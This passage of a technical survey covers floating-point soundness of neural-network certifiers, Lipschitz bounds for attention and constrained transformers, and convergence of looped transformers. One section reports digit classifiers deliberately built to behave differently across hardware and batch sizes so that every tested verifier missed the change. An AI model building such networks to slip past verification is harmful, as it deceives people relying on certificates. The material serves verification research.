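Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, starting from standard properties of spectral norms. The certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and nobody has proved that it implements the theory. Its real-arithmetic part reproduces the outputs of the Dafny certifier on the three image networks, and Murray audited the rest by hand. He used generative AI to develop both the proofs and the program. Rocq checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but it doesn't check the Python code. The remaining risk in the proofs is that a theorem states the wrong thing.

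The theory also assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest representable number and that very small results keep as many digits as the format allows. TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, replaces very small float32 results with zero, so Murray ran his networks in NumPy, a numerical library for Python. He worked out larger error constants that cover TensorFlow's behaviour, but has not checked that extension in Rocq.

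Low precision is a more serious limit, because the bounds are useful only if $n_\ell u$ is much smaller than 1. In float16, the certifier certified nothing. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which keeps only 8 binary digits, so $u=2^{-8}$. The largest model adds up 5,792 products at a time, which makes $n_\ell u$ about 23. Modern chips usually add such products in float32, which reduces the error considerably, but Murray leaves analyzing this to future work. His theory also does not yet cover LipNeXt's pooling step, because computing square roots introduces rounding error.

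Hu and colleagues do not state which arithmetic they used to compute their certificates, so their figures describe the real-arithmetic network. With natural weights the error is probably small for most images, as it was in Murray's tests, but the networks he tested ran in float32 and were thousands of times smaller than theirs.

### Outward rounding and the order of addition

A certifier can avoid slow exact fractions by using outward rounding, which replaces each number with an interval and, after every operation, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. With three decimal places, one third becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Multiplying that by three gives 0.999 to 1.002, which contains the true value 1. Many neural-network verifiers use this technique, and their developers call them sound under floating-point arithmetic.

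*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that that claim covers less than users may think. Outward rounding guarantees that the interval contains the result in real arithmetic, but the deployed network computes a different number, which can lie outside the interval.

The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Take the float32 numbers 1, 1, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$. Added from left to right they give 2, and no step needs rounding, so outward rounding returns an interval that contains only 2. If $2^{24}$ comes first, adding either 1 changes nothing, because the result rounds back to $2^{24}$. The sum is then 0, which lies outside that interval. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, so the order can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of images processed together, and can even change from one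 run to the next.

Szász and colleagues prove that if a system may add numbers in any order, then for every fixed rounding mode there are numbers and an order for which the outward-rounded interval misses a possible output. Outward rounding is safe if the system always uses one known order and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Obvious candidates, such as decreasing order, do not always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard in general.

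Eight verifiers were tested in ten configurations on digit classifiers deliberately built to behave differently in different computing environments. One classifier labelled 98.11 percent of the test images correctly when PyTorch processed ten images at a time on a graphics processor, but only 0.11 percent when it processed one at a time on the same hardware. Every configuration missed both a change of behaviour caused by a different number format and the hardest case involving the order of addition, so none of the tested verifiers was sound for deployed networks. Ordinary networks are not built this way, and their outputs usually vary only slightly between environments. But a verifier used to judge models from untrusted sources has to reject malicious networks too.

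Murray's error bound holds for every order of addition because it depends on the sizes of the terms, not their sequence, although the Rocq proof covers only addition from left to right. The bound is loose. For the four numbers above, it allows an error of about 8 around the true sum of 2, which covers both 2 and 0. It still requires a known number format and rounding rule. Specialised chips and fused operations, which combine several steps and round only once, may follow other rules.

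Szász and colleagues expect that any verifier sound for deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the environment. Anyone relying on a certificate then has to keep to those assumptions, which include the number format, the rounding rule and, for outward rounding, the exact order of operations. A software update or a new graphics processor can violate them even if the weights stay the same.

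## Transformers, whose global bound is missing or enormous

LipNeXt leaves attention out because no simple Lipschitz bound covers it. Language models can't avoid attention so easily, since nearly all of them are transformers, which alternate attention layers with small ordinary networks called MLPs. Attention works on a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. For tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it computes

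$$\begin{aligned}
s_{ij}&=x_i^\top A\,x_j,\\
P_{ij}&=e^{s_{ij}}\big/\textstyle\sum_k e^{s_{ik}},\\
f_i&=\textstyle\sum_j P_{ij}\,Vx_j.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses a learned matrix $A$ to score how much token $j$ matters to token $i$. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The third multiplies each token by another learned matrix, $V$, and averages the results using these weights. A real layer runs several of these heads in parallel and combines their outputs, but the formulas below are for one head.

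### Three tokens and a slope without limit

Let the tokens be the single numbers $x$, $a$ and $-a$, and let $A=V=1$. The first output is

$$f_1(x)=\frac{x\,e^{x^2}+a\,e^{ax}-a\,e^{-ax}}{e^{x^2}+e^{ax}+e^{-ax}}.$$

At $x=0$ all three scores are zero, so each token has weight $\tfrac13$ and the output is 0. The slope there is

$$f_1'(0)=\frac{2a^2+1}{3}.$$

The $\tfrac13$ is the first token's weight on itself, and $2a^2/3$ is the variance of the three tokens. The slope is 67 at $a=10$ and 6,667 at $a=100$, and it grows without bound as $a$ increases, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

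The slope is steep because a small change in $x$ determines which of the two distant tokens gets the weight. With $a=10$, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output to 5.76, and at $x=0.5$ the output is 9.92. The output moves almost the whole distance $a$ when $x$ changes by a few multiples of $1/a$.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention with nonzero weight matrices has no global Lipschitz constant in any $p$-norm, even with bias terms added to the scores. They expect trouble in training when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

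### Bounding the tokens

The slope can grow without limit only if the tokens can. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if no token is longer than $R$, the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

Distances here are Euclidean and measured over all tokens together. In text generators, where each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, $4n+1$ becomes $n+1$. The bound grows like $R^2$ with the length of the token vectors and like $\sqrt n$ with the number of tokens.

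The growth with $n$ is unavoidable in this norm. If most tokens put their weight on the same one, moving that token by 0.1 moves nearly all $n$ outputs by about 0.1, so the total output change has Euclidean length about $0.1\sqrt n$. Castin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for $V=I$, which holds up to sequence lengths far beyond those of the trained models they examined. If distance is instead the largest movement of any single token, the input and output changes are both about 0.1 and the factor $\sqrt n$ disappears.

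They also give a bound that does not depend on $n$, but it contains $e^{2\|A\|R^2}$. For unit weights and $R=10$ it is about $2\times10^{89}$.

Most transformers keep the tokens bounded, because a normalisation layer rescales each one to a nearly fixed length before attention. But normalisation has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero. For example, in one dimension it sends 0.001 to 1 and $-0.001$ to $-1$. Castin and colleagues suggest applying their bound with $R=1$ to normalisation and attention together. This works only if every token has length at least some $r > 0$ before normalisation, and the bound then needs an extra factor of $1/r$. Software usually adds a small constant before dividing, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but still very large.

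The theorem concerns the worst input, so they also measured attention layers of the language models BERT and GPT-2 on real text. They fed in passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news stories, and computed the Jacobian norm of a layer by power iteration. In most cases the norm grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. It grew like $\sqrt n$ with token vectors constructed to be difficult. In the trained GPT-2, the norm sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$ on real text, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors.

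They also prove that, for almost every set of token directions, the slope stops growing with $R$ once $R$ is large enough. The three-token example is an exception because the zero token's scores are tied. Tied scores have probability zero, but at any finite $R$ there is a steep region of positive width around them. At $a=10$ the region is a few tenths wide, so random sampling can easily miss it.

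### Changing the formula

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in the score with minus the squared distance between the two tokens, after multiplying both by the same learned matrix. In the three-token example the distant tokens then receive almost no weight. The slope at $x=0$ becomes

$$\frac{1+4a^2e^{-a^2}}{1+2e^{-a^2}},$$

which is about 1 at $a=10$ and never exceeds 1.65 for any $a$.

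They proved that this version, called L2 attention, has a Lipschitz bound that depends on the input's length but not on the size of its tokens. The bound grows like $\sqrt n\log n$ in the Euclidean norm and like $\log n$ in the maximum norm. It can fail if the attention uses different matrices for the two tokens. Kim and colleagues wanted the bound for building invertible networks. If a layer $\phi$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that $x+\phi(x)$ can be inverted by repeating a simple step. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions a transformer can still represent when its layers are Lipschitz by design.

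The drawback is that the bound describes a different model. It offers nothing for a transformer that somebody has already trained with dot products.

### A local bound from the attention weights

For an existing model, one can compute a bound at a given input from the weights in $P$. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved that the Jacobian norm of attention at input $X$ is at most

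$$\|V\|\left(\|P\|+2\|X\|^2\|A\|\,\max_i\|M(P_i)\|\right),\qquad M(p)=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of all tokens, $P_i$ is the list of weights for token $i$, and $M(P_i)$ is the Jacobian of the softmax. Its norm is close to zero when one token has nearly all the weight and small when many tokens share it equally. The norm is largest, at $\tfrac12$, when two tokens have half the weight each. Yudin and colleagues bound this norm by $p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights. On a large vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, this bound was on average 3.5 percent too high.

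On 5,000 ImageNet images, their bound was tighter than the earlier ones in every head and layer of that model. In theory it can grow faster with $n$ than the bound of Castin and colleagues, but at 196 tokens the softmax Jacobians were small enough that it was still tighter. They also improved the constant in the bound for all tokens up to length $R$, to $\|V\|\sqrt n\,(1+2R^2\|A\|)$. The results for the three tokens with $a=10$ compare as follows.

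| Result | Value | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 67 | at $(0,10,-10)$ |
| Yudin and colleagues, local | 134 | at $(0,10,-10)$ |
| Yudin and colleagues, improved constant | 348 | all three-token inputs with $R=10$ |
| Castin and colleagues | 625 | all three-token inputs with $R=10$ |
| Castin and colleagues, independent of $n$ | $2\times10^{89}$ | any number of tokens with $R=10$ |

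The local bound holds at one point, $X$. Yudin and colleagues note that it extends by continuity to a neighbourhood of $X$, but continuity does not determine the size of that neighbourhood. At $x=0.5$, the second token has 99 percent of the weight and the local bound is about 8, but at $x=0$, half a unit away, the slope is 67. Certifying a radius would require a limit on how fast the weights can change.

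Yudin and colleagues also used their formula in training, adding a penalty that pushes the attention weights towards distributions with small softmax Jacobians. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one version of the penalty raised accuracy under an iterative attack from 13.1 to 18.9 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.1 to 88.8 percent. Under a stronger attack with half the perturbation size, accuracy rose only from 2.1 to 3.6 percent. The penalty makes the network less sensitive on the data but does not certify a bound on its sensitivity.

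### Holding the weight norms during training

These results concern single layers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained whole language models while enforcing a Lipschitz bound at every training step. They measured each token vector by its RMS norm, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its dimension. They measured the distance between two sequences by the largest RMS norm of the difference at any token position. Matrix norms below are the operator norms induced by the RMS norm.

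The method relies on Muon, an optimizer that rescales each update so that it stretches all directions about equally. The norm of an update is then at most the learning rate. This limits how much a weight matrix can grow in one step, so the training program can shrink the matrix by at least that much. The more common optimizer AdamW gives no such limit.

They compared several ways of removing the excess. Spectral normalisation scales down the whole matrix when its norm exceeds a cap. Their own method, spectral soft cap, mainly affects the directions that the matrix stretches most. It replaces each stretching factor $\sigma$ with $z=\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$, then replaces $z$ with $z+\alpha z^3$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a factor of 1 falls to 0.973, while a factor of 0.1 changes by about three parts in a million. They prove that, with Muon, a suitable $\alpha$ always keeps the norm under the cap.

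In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon gave lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW at the same loss. Two image classifiers with 45 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 had bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and larger perturbations were needed to fool the one with the lower bound.

### From weight norms to a bound on the model

Newhouse and colleagues changed the residual connections first. For ordinary residual blocks, the parallel rule multiplies the bound by $1+L_\phi$ each time. Theirs output a weighted average,

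$$(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\phi(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of residual connections. This multiplies the bound by $1-\alpha+\alpha L_\phi$, which is 1 if $L_\phi=1$. With 24 connections and $L_\phi=2$, the total is 2.7 instead of $3^{24}$, about 280 billion.

They also removed the normalisation layers and changed the attention scores. The matrix $A$ is a product of two learned matrices that turn tokens into queries $q$ and keys $k$, and $V$ turns tokens into values $v$. Dividing the product of $q$ and $k$ by the dimension, instead of by its square root as usual, gives attention a Lipschitz bound in $(q,k,v)$ of

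$$\max\big(1,\;\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big).$$

The norms are the largest RMS norm of any token, so the distance between two inputs is how far the token that changes most has moved. The bound therefore doesn't depend on sequence length.

The formula requires a limit on the size of the token vectors in every layer. Training limits the vectors that represent tokens at the input, called embeddings, to an RMS norm of at most 1. The calculation then tracks how much each block could enlarge these vectors, and a second pass multiplies the Lipschitz bounds. The resulting bound holds for sequences of any length whose embeddings stay within this limit.

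The tokens never grow and the bound stays small if the weight norms are 1, but the bound becomes enormous if they are larger. In a 12-layer model with every weight norm at 16, these rules allow tokens to reach an RMS norm of about $10^{25}$. Each attention layer multiplies the bound by roughly the square of the token norm allowed at its depth, so the exponent of the final bound grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

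### A bound of 10 and a bound of $10^{264}$

A model with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted 60 percent of tokens correctly on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text, starting from a recipe optimised for speed. The table also includes their version of LipsFormer, an earlier design by Qi and colleagues.

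| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-optimised baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
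| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Keeping the model 10-Lipschitz cuts its accuracy by nearly half. Its perplexity is about 156, compared with 27 for the baseline. Raising the cap to 16 and training on four times as much text recovered the accuracy, but the bound rose to $10^{264}$.

That bound excludes practically nothing. Float32 numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, and the bound allows a change of that size in the embeddings to move the output by $10^{257}$. The largest float32 number is about $10^{38}$. Newhouse and colleagues present the figure as a limitation and suggest tighter, LipSDP-style methods as future work.

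Even the bound of 10 is not quite a certificate for the running program, because power iteration can underestimate the weight norms and some of the matrix products use 8-bit numbers, whose rounding the proof leaves out. The published rule for the MLP also mistakenly applies one correction twice. The MLP uses GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU whose steepest slope is 1.1289, and the design divides GeLU by 1.1289 to give it a Lipschitz constant of 1. The rule then divides the MLP's bound by 1.1289 again. If all weight norms are 1, this makes the model's bound about 6 percent too low, so the bound of 10 should be 10.6.

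### Why small activations do not prove a smaller constant

The last column of the table gives the largest value inside each network on one batch of 393,000 tokens. For the most accurate constrained model it was 160, while the worst-case calculation allows values many orders of magnitude larger, so the layers do not all stretch by their maximum on ordinary text. Smaller values also make low-precision arithmetic work better.

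Activations measured on a batch don't prove a smaller Lipschitz constant, because they show how large values are, while the constant limits how fast values change. For example, $\sin(10^6x)$ stays between $-1$ and 1 but has a Lipschitz constant of one million. Text outside the batch could also produce larger activations. A proven limit on token size for all permitted inputs would help, because the attention formula could use that limit instead of its own worst case. Measuring Jacobian norms on the same batch would test sensitivity directly, but would give only a lower bound on the constant.

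The comparison with the unconstrained baseline's largest activation of 148,480 probably overstates the effect of the weight constraint. That baseline squares its ReLU outputs, which produces large values, while the constrained model uses the scaled GeLU. A second unconstrained baseline had a largest activation of 1,464.

### Larger constrained models in 2026

Later work has applied norm constraints to larger language models, mainly to make training faster and more stable. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, hold the norm of each hidden weight matrix fixed throughout training. They trained a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters and another model with 8 billion that uses about 1 billion at a time. Both outperformed models trained with AdamW and Muon. Activations in the smaller model stayed a constant size, while some in the AdamW model grew about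 a hundred times larger.

Fixing the norm of every matrix does not by itself give a useful bound on the model. In one set of tests, a norm of about twice the standard scale worked best, and when norms exceed 1, the worst-case amplification still multiplies from layer to layer. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) argues that weight constraints can take over the stabilising role of normalisation layers. Replacing those layers would remove one obstacle to a bound, because normalisation is very steep near zero.

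It is unclear whether strict constraints are the best choice for long training. *MuonGS* (2026) lets the weight norms grow slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. In long runs with up to 1 billion parameters, models trained this way predicted better than models trained with the optimizer MuonH. If this holds at larger scale, the method that produces the best text predictors will also loosen any bound computed from the weight norms.

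*ROAD* (2026) bounds a transformer component used in adversarial training. It scales each of $B$ residual blocks by $1/B$, and because $(1+t/B)^B$ never exceeds $e^t$, the bound does not grow with depth. But this bound applies at initialization, and training can change the scales.

### What the constant says about text

A Lipschitz constant over embeddings covers every vector in a region, but a text can contain only the vectors in the model's vocabulary. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the inputs are therefore finite in number and bounded, so bounds such as that of Castin and colleagues apply. For texts of a fixed length, a Lipschitz constant exists because it is the largest of finitely many ratios, but there are too many to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens.

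This constant can be much smaller than the one for the continuous region. Suppose that in the three-token example, with $a=10$, the first token can only be 0 or 0.5. Replacing 0 with 0.5 moves the output from 0 to 9.92, a ratio of 19.8, although the slope at 0 is 67. A local slope can also be too low, as it is at 0.5, where it is 0.75. Local slopes don't determine the constant here because a vocabulary is a set of isolated points, not a convex region.

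Multiplying a continuous bound by the distance between two words' embeddings limits how much substituting one word for the other can change the output. In the 10-Lipschitz model, two unrelated embeddings of RMS norm 1 are typically about 1.4 apart, so the bound allows the output scores to change by up to 14 in RMS norm. No two outputs can differ by more than about 16 anyway, because the model's activations never exceed 1 and it multiplies its final scores by 8. The bound is more informative for tokens with nearly identical embeddings, or when the input vectors do not come from text, as in prompt tuning, which trains extra input vectors.

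The norms above cannot measure the insertion or deletion of a word, because the two texts then have different lengths. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one collection of tokens would have to move to become the other. But a small distance between embeddings does not guarantee a small difference in meaning. Adding the word "not" to a long contract hardly moves the collection of tokens, but sometimes it should completely change a model's answer.

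## Looped transformers and whether the repeated block converges

An ordinary transformer passes its input through each block once. A looped transformer repeatedly applies the same block, or few blocks, to a hidden state, the array of token vectors inside the model. Two blocks repeated ten times take as much computation as twenty different blocks but need the weights of only two.

Most looped models have three parts. The first layers turn the text into an input array $e$, the repeated block updates the hidden state $h$, and the last layers turn the final state into predictions. One step of the loop is

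$$h_{t+1}=G(h_t,e).$$

The weights don't determine the number of steps, so a user can run more of them on a harder problem. If the state approaches a fixed point, extra steps do no harm, and the program can stop once the state has almost stopped changing. If it doesn't, a model trained with eight steps may lose accuracy with twelve, which researchers call overthinking. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) argues that only a fixed point makes it safe to run a loop for any number of steps.

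The input $e$ enters at every step because a contraction has only one fixed point, by the Banach theorem. A contracting loop that read its input only at the start would therefore converge to the same state for every input. For example, the loop $h/2+1$ always converges to 2, while $h/2+e$ converges to $2e$. Labovich proves a weaker limit for loops that are not contractions. If the block does not re-read its input, then for almost all weights its fixed points are isolated, and the input can only determine which point in a fixed list the loop reaches.

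Deep equilibrium models, which Shaojie Bai and colleagues introduced in 2019, replace the fixed number of steps with an equation solver that looks for a state with $G(h,e)=h$. Training differentiates at that solution, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of solver steps. The basic design doesn't guarantee that the solver succeeds. Monotone operator equilibrium networks, which Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter proposed in 2020, restrict the weights so that exactly one fixed point exists. The guarantee covers a simple layer (a matrix followed by an activation function), not a transformer block.

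### What Parcae constrains

Looped transformers are hard to train because the hidden state can grow out of control. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trace this to one part of the loop. They write a step as

$$h_{t+1}=\bar A h_t+\bar B e+\bar R(h_t,e).$$

The first term is the carry, the part of the previous state that the loop keeps. The second adds the input, and $\bar R$ contains everything nonlinear, including attention and the MLPs. The analysis drops $\bar R$, which leaves a linear loop that is stable when the spectral radius of $\bar A$ is below 1. Some earlier designs had a spectral radius of exactly 1, and others left $\bar A$ unconstrained.

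Parcae makes $\bar A$ a diagonal matrix with the entries

$$\bar A_i=\exp\!\left(-\Delta_i\,e^{\lambda_i}\right),\qquad \Delta_i>0,$$

which lie between 0 and 1 whatever values training gives to $\Delta_i$ and $\lambda_i$. The paper calls the constrained quantity a spectral norm in some places and a spectral radius in others. For this matrix the two are equal.

Prairie and colleagues trained models with and without the constraint at five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. Parcae, which uses the constraint, trained successfully at all five, while the unconstrained baseline did so only at the lowest. In the runs that diverged, the spectral radius of $\bar A$ had reached 1 or more. A Parcae model with 1.3 billion parameters also scored higher than an ordinary transformer of the same size.

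But the running model contains $\bar R$, and the stability result does not. A loop with a single number as its state shows what can go wrong:

$$h_{t+1}=\tfrac12h_t-2\tanh(h_t).$$

The function tanh rises from $-1$ to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. The carry is $\tfrac12$, so the loop meets Parcae's condition. The state 0 is a fixed point, but the slope of the whole step there is $\tfrac12-2=-1.5$, so a small deviation changes sign and grows by half at every step. From almost any start, the state ends up alternating between about 1.03 and $-1.03$.

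### Bounded, convergent and correct

The state in this example never settles, but it does stay bounded. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, proves that this much holds for a small variant of Parcae. His blocks normalise their input with LayerNorm, which subtracts each token's mean and divides by its spread. The block's contribution $f$ to the next state therefore never exceeds some length $B$. If every entry of the carry is at most $\rho<1$, then

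$$\|h_t\|\le\rho^t\|h_0\|+\frac{B(1-\rho^t)}{1-\rho},$$

and the state ends up within about $B/(1-\rho)$ of zero. The loop maps the ball of that radius into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem, which says that a continuous map from a closed ball into itself has a fixed point, there is one inside.

Neither result implies that the loop reaches the fixed point. In the one-number example, $B=2$ and $\rho=\tfrac12$, so the limit is 4. The fixed point guaranteed by Brouwer's theorem is 0, and the loop moves away from it. Guaranteeing convergence requires a further property, such as contraction. Even a loop that converges can settle on a state from which the last layers produce a wrong answer, so correctness has to be checked separately.

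Buehlmaier compared the Banach condition with actual behaviour in a toy loop without attention or normalisation:

$$h_{t+1}=0.368\,h_t+\tanh(g\,Wh_t+e).$$

Here $W$ is a random $8\times8$ matrix with spectral norm 5.39, and $g$ is an adjustable gain. Since the slope of tanh is at most 1, the step has a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.368+5.39g$. This bound is below 1 when $g<0.117$, so the loop must converge from every starting point. When run, the loop settled for gains up to 0.25 and wandered without settling for gains of 0.30 and above.

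The condition is therefore stricter than necessary by a factor of more than two. Buehlmaier attributes this to the condition's use of the steepest slope of tanh, since the slopes near the fixed point are smaller. The condition is probably also too strict because it uses the spectral norm of $W$, which for a random matrix is usually much larger than the spectral radius. Between 0.117 and 0.25, Buehlmaier observed convergence in his runs, but there is no proof of it.

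### A disturbance that grows and then dies

To show how far the spectral norm, the largest stretch in one step, can lie above the spectral radius, Buehlmaier uses the shear matrix

$$S=\begin{bmatrix}0.9&5\\0&0.9\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out, but the spectral norm is 5.16. After $t$ steps, the disturbance $(0,1)$ has become $(5t\cdot0.9^{t-1},\,0.9^t)$. Its length grows from 1 to 5.1 after one step, peaks at 19.4 after nine or ten, and doesn't fall below 1 until step 55.

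If the loop stopped after eight steps, the disturbance would be 19 times its initial size. A spectral radius below 1 therefore gives little protection against such growth in a model that runs a small, fixed number of steps.

Buehlmaier then measured both numbers in the full block, with attention, an MLP and LayerNorm. He used random weights, 32 numbers per token and sequences of 16 tokens. The carry was scalar, so every coordinate kept the same fraction of its old value. He counted a state as a fixed point if one more step changed it by less than one part in a billion. The table gives the results for one network, and for ten networks with different random weights.

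| Carry | Spectral norm, one network | Spectral radius, same network | Mean spectral radius, networks that settled | Did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.735 | 0.928 | 0.841 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 1.481 | 0.901 | 0.896 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 1.302 | 0.968 | 0.947 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.90 | 1.041 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 1.018 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 2 of 10 |

At every fixed point he found with a scalar carry, the Jacobian's spectral norm was above 1 and its spectral radius was below 1. The loop is therefore not a contraction in Euclidean distance, even near these attracting fixed points.

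The spectral radius is the less surprising half of this result, because he found the fixed points by running the loop and, as Labovich notes, iteration in practice never reaches a fixed point whose spectral radius is above 1. Networks with only such fixed points would appear in the last column. After 20,000 steps, the relative changes in that column's networks still ranged from one part in 10,000 to one part in ten. Buehlmaier cautions that these networks might settle later.

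LayerNorm makes the spectral norm fall towards 1 as the carry $\rho$ grows. At a fixed point $h$, the block's contribution $f$ has to replace what the carry loses, so $f=(1-\rho)h$. If $f$ has length 2, the state $h$ has length 4 when $\rho=0.5$ and 20 when $\rho=0.9$. LayerNorm divides by the spread of the state, so a larger state makes the block less sensitive. In these networks the Lipschitz constant of $f$ at the fixed point was about $2.5(1-\rho)$. Adding the carry gives the bound $\rho+2.5(1-\rho)$, which approaches 1 but stays above it.

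With unequal carries, the norm did fall below 1 in two cases. It was 0.992 when 31 coordinates had a carry of 0.5 and one had 0.99, and 0.997 when the carries rose evenly from 0.5 to 0.99. Both loops contract near their fixed points, but very slowly. The first took 1,535 steps to settle, while a loop with every carry at 0.5 took 168.

Larger networks settled less reliably. At a carry of 0.9, Buehlmaier tested 100 random networks at each of four widths. The share that did not settle rose from 17 percent at 32 numbers per token to 29 percent at 256. Among the networks that settled, the average time to do so rose from about 1,200 steps to 4,800. Large language models use thousands of numbers per token, but their weights are trained, so this trend does not establish how they behave.

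### A trained model that loses its answer

Buehlmaier also trained small looped transformers on a copying task. The model has to reproduce the first symbol of a sequence at the end, after a run of blank tokens. Each position can attend only to itself and the position before it, so the symbol moves one place per step. With six blanks, the symbol needs seven steps to reach the end, and Buehlmaier trained the model with eight.

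The trained model was always right at eight steps, but its accuracy fell to 89 percent at nine steps and 42 percent at ten, and it was no better than guessing from twelve steps on. The loop still converges. On the two inputs examined, training made the fixed point more stable, lowering the spectral radius there from 0.84 to about 0.72, but the model could no longer decode the answer from the state at that point.

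The model decodes its answer from a state that is still changing. After eight steps, the spectral radius of the Jacobian was 1.24 for one input and 1.66 for the other. The fixed point may still contain the symbol in a form that differently trained last layers could recover, but Buehlmaier did not test this. He trained another model with the number of steps drawn at random between 7 and 16. It was accurate across most of that range and got worse outside it, so varying the number of steps in training widened the range over which the model was accurate but did not remove its limits.

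These experiments are very small. The trained models have at most 32 numbers per token, and all the computation took only hours on a laptop. The models use LayerNorm, while Parcae's use a related method that does not subtract the mean. The experiments prove that stability and correctness can occur separately, but not that they do so in large models.

### Damping and a test at run time

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses convergence to decide when a model should stop. The model, FPRM, has 7 million parameters and solves puzzles such as Sudoku. Between steps it multiplies the state by a factor $\alpha$ and adds the input again. If the stack of layers has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, the whole step has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\alpha\lambda$, so the step is a contraction when $\alpha\lambda<1$.

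That theorem does not cover the trained model, because training adjusts both $\alpha$ and the layers, and nothing keeps the product below 1. Movahedi and colleagues saw that for some inputs the state kept moving around a small region without converging. Their remedy is damping, which moves the state only part of the way:

$$z_{t+1}=\eta\,G(z_t)+(1-\eta)\,z_t.$$

Damping the loop with step size $\eta$ leaves its fixed points unchanged but turns each eigenvalue $\mu$ of the Jacobian into $1-\eta(1-\mu)$. If every eigenvalue has a real part below 1, a small enough $\eta$ brings them all inside the unit circle, and the damped loop converges from starts close enough to the fixed point.

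In the one-number loop, the eigenvalue at zero is $-1.5$, and damping with $\eta=\tfrac12$ changes it to $-0.25$. The damped step is $\tfrac34h-\tanh h$, whose slope lies between $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$. It is therefore a contraction on the whole line, and the loop now converges to 0 from every starting point. Damping cannot help when the eigenvalue is 2, because the damped eigenvalue is $1+\eta$, which is above 1 for every positive $\eta$.

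FPRM does not know its eigenvalues, so it adjusts $\eta$ as it runs. After each step it computes the relative residual

$$r=\frac{\|z-G(z)\|_\infty}{\|G(z)\|_\infty},$$

with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid dividing by zero. If $r$ has not improved for several steps, the program reduces $\eta$. It stops when $r$ falls below a tolerance, which was 0.1 in the experiments on stopping. The residual uses the undamped step $G(z)$, and this matters, because with $\eta=0.01$ the damped step would be short wherever the state was. During training the program also stops when $\eta$ becomes too small, which is not evidence of convergence.

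The residual worked well as a stopping rule. FPRM solved 94.2 percent of the puzzles in a hard Sudoku collection, compared with a reported 74.7 percent for the Tiny Recursive Model, a looped model of the same size. FPRM used more steps on puzzles with more empty cells. On a task that requires tracking a sequence of permutations, it trained on sequences of length 32 and was 98.1 percent accurate at length 128. The residual does not test whether a Sudoku solution is correct, but a program can easily check the finished grid against the rules.

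### Attractor Models: contraction assumed, then observed

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) applies the equilibrium idea to language models of up to 770 million parameters. In its Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer produces an initial output for each token, and a smaller repeated block refines it. A solver searches for the block's fixed point and stops when the relative residual is small or it reaches the step limit.

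Their theory assumes that the block maps some ball into itself and has a Lipschitz constant $L<1$ there, so by the Banach theorem it has a unique fixed point in the ball. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this for a trained transformer block, and report that the Jacobian norm at the fixed point was "generally" below 1 in their experiments. Because the Jacobian changes continuously, a norm below 1 at one point implies contraction in some neighbourhood of it. But the size of that neighbourhood is unknown, and the theorem requires a ball that contains the starting proposal.

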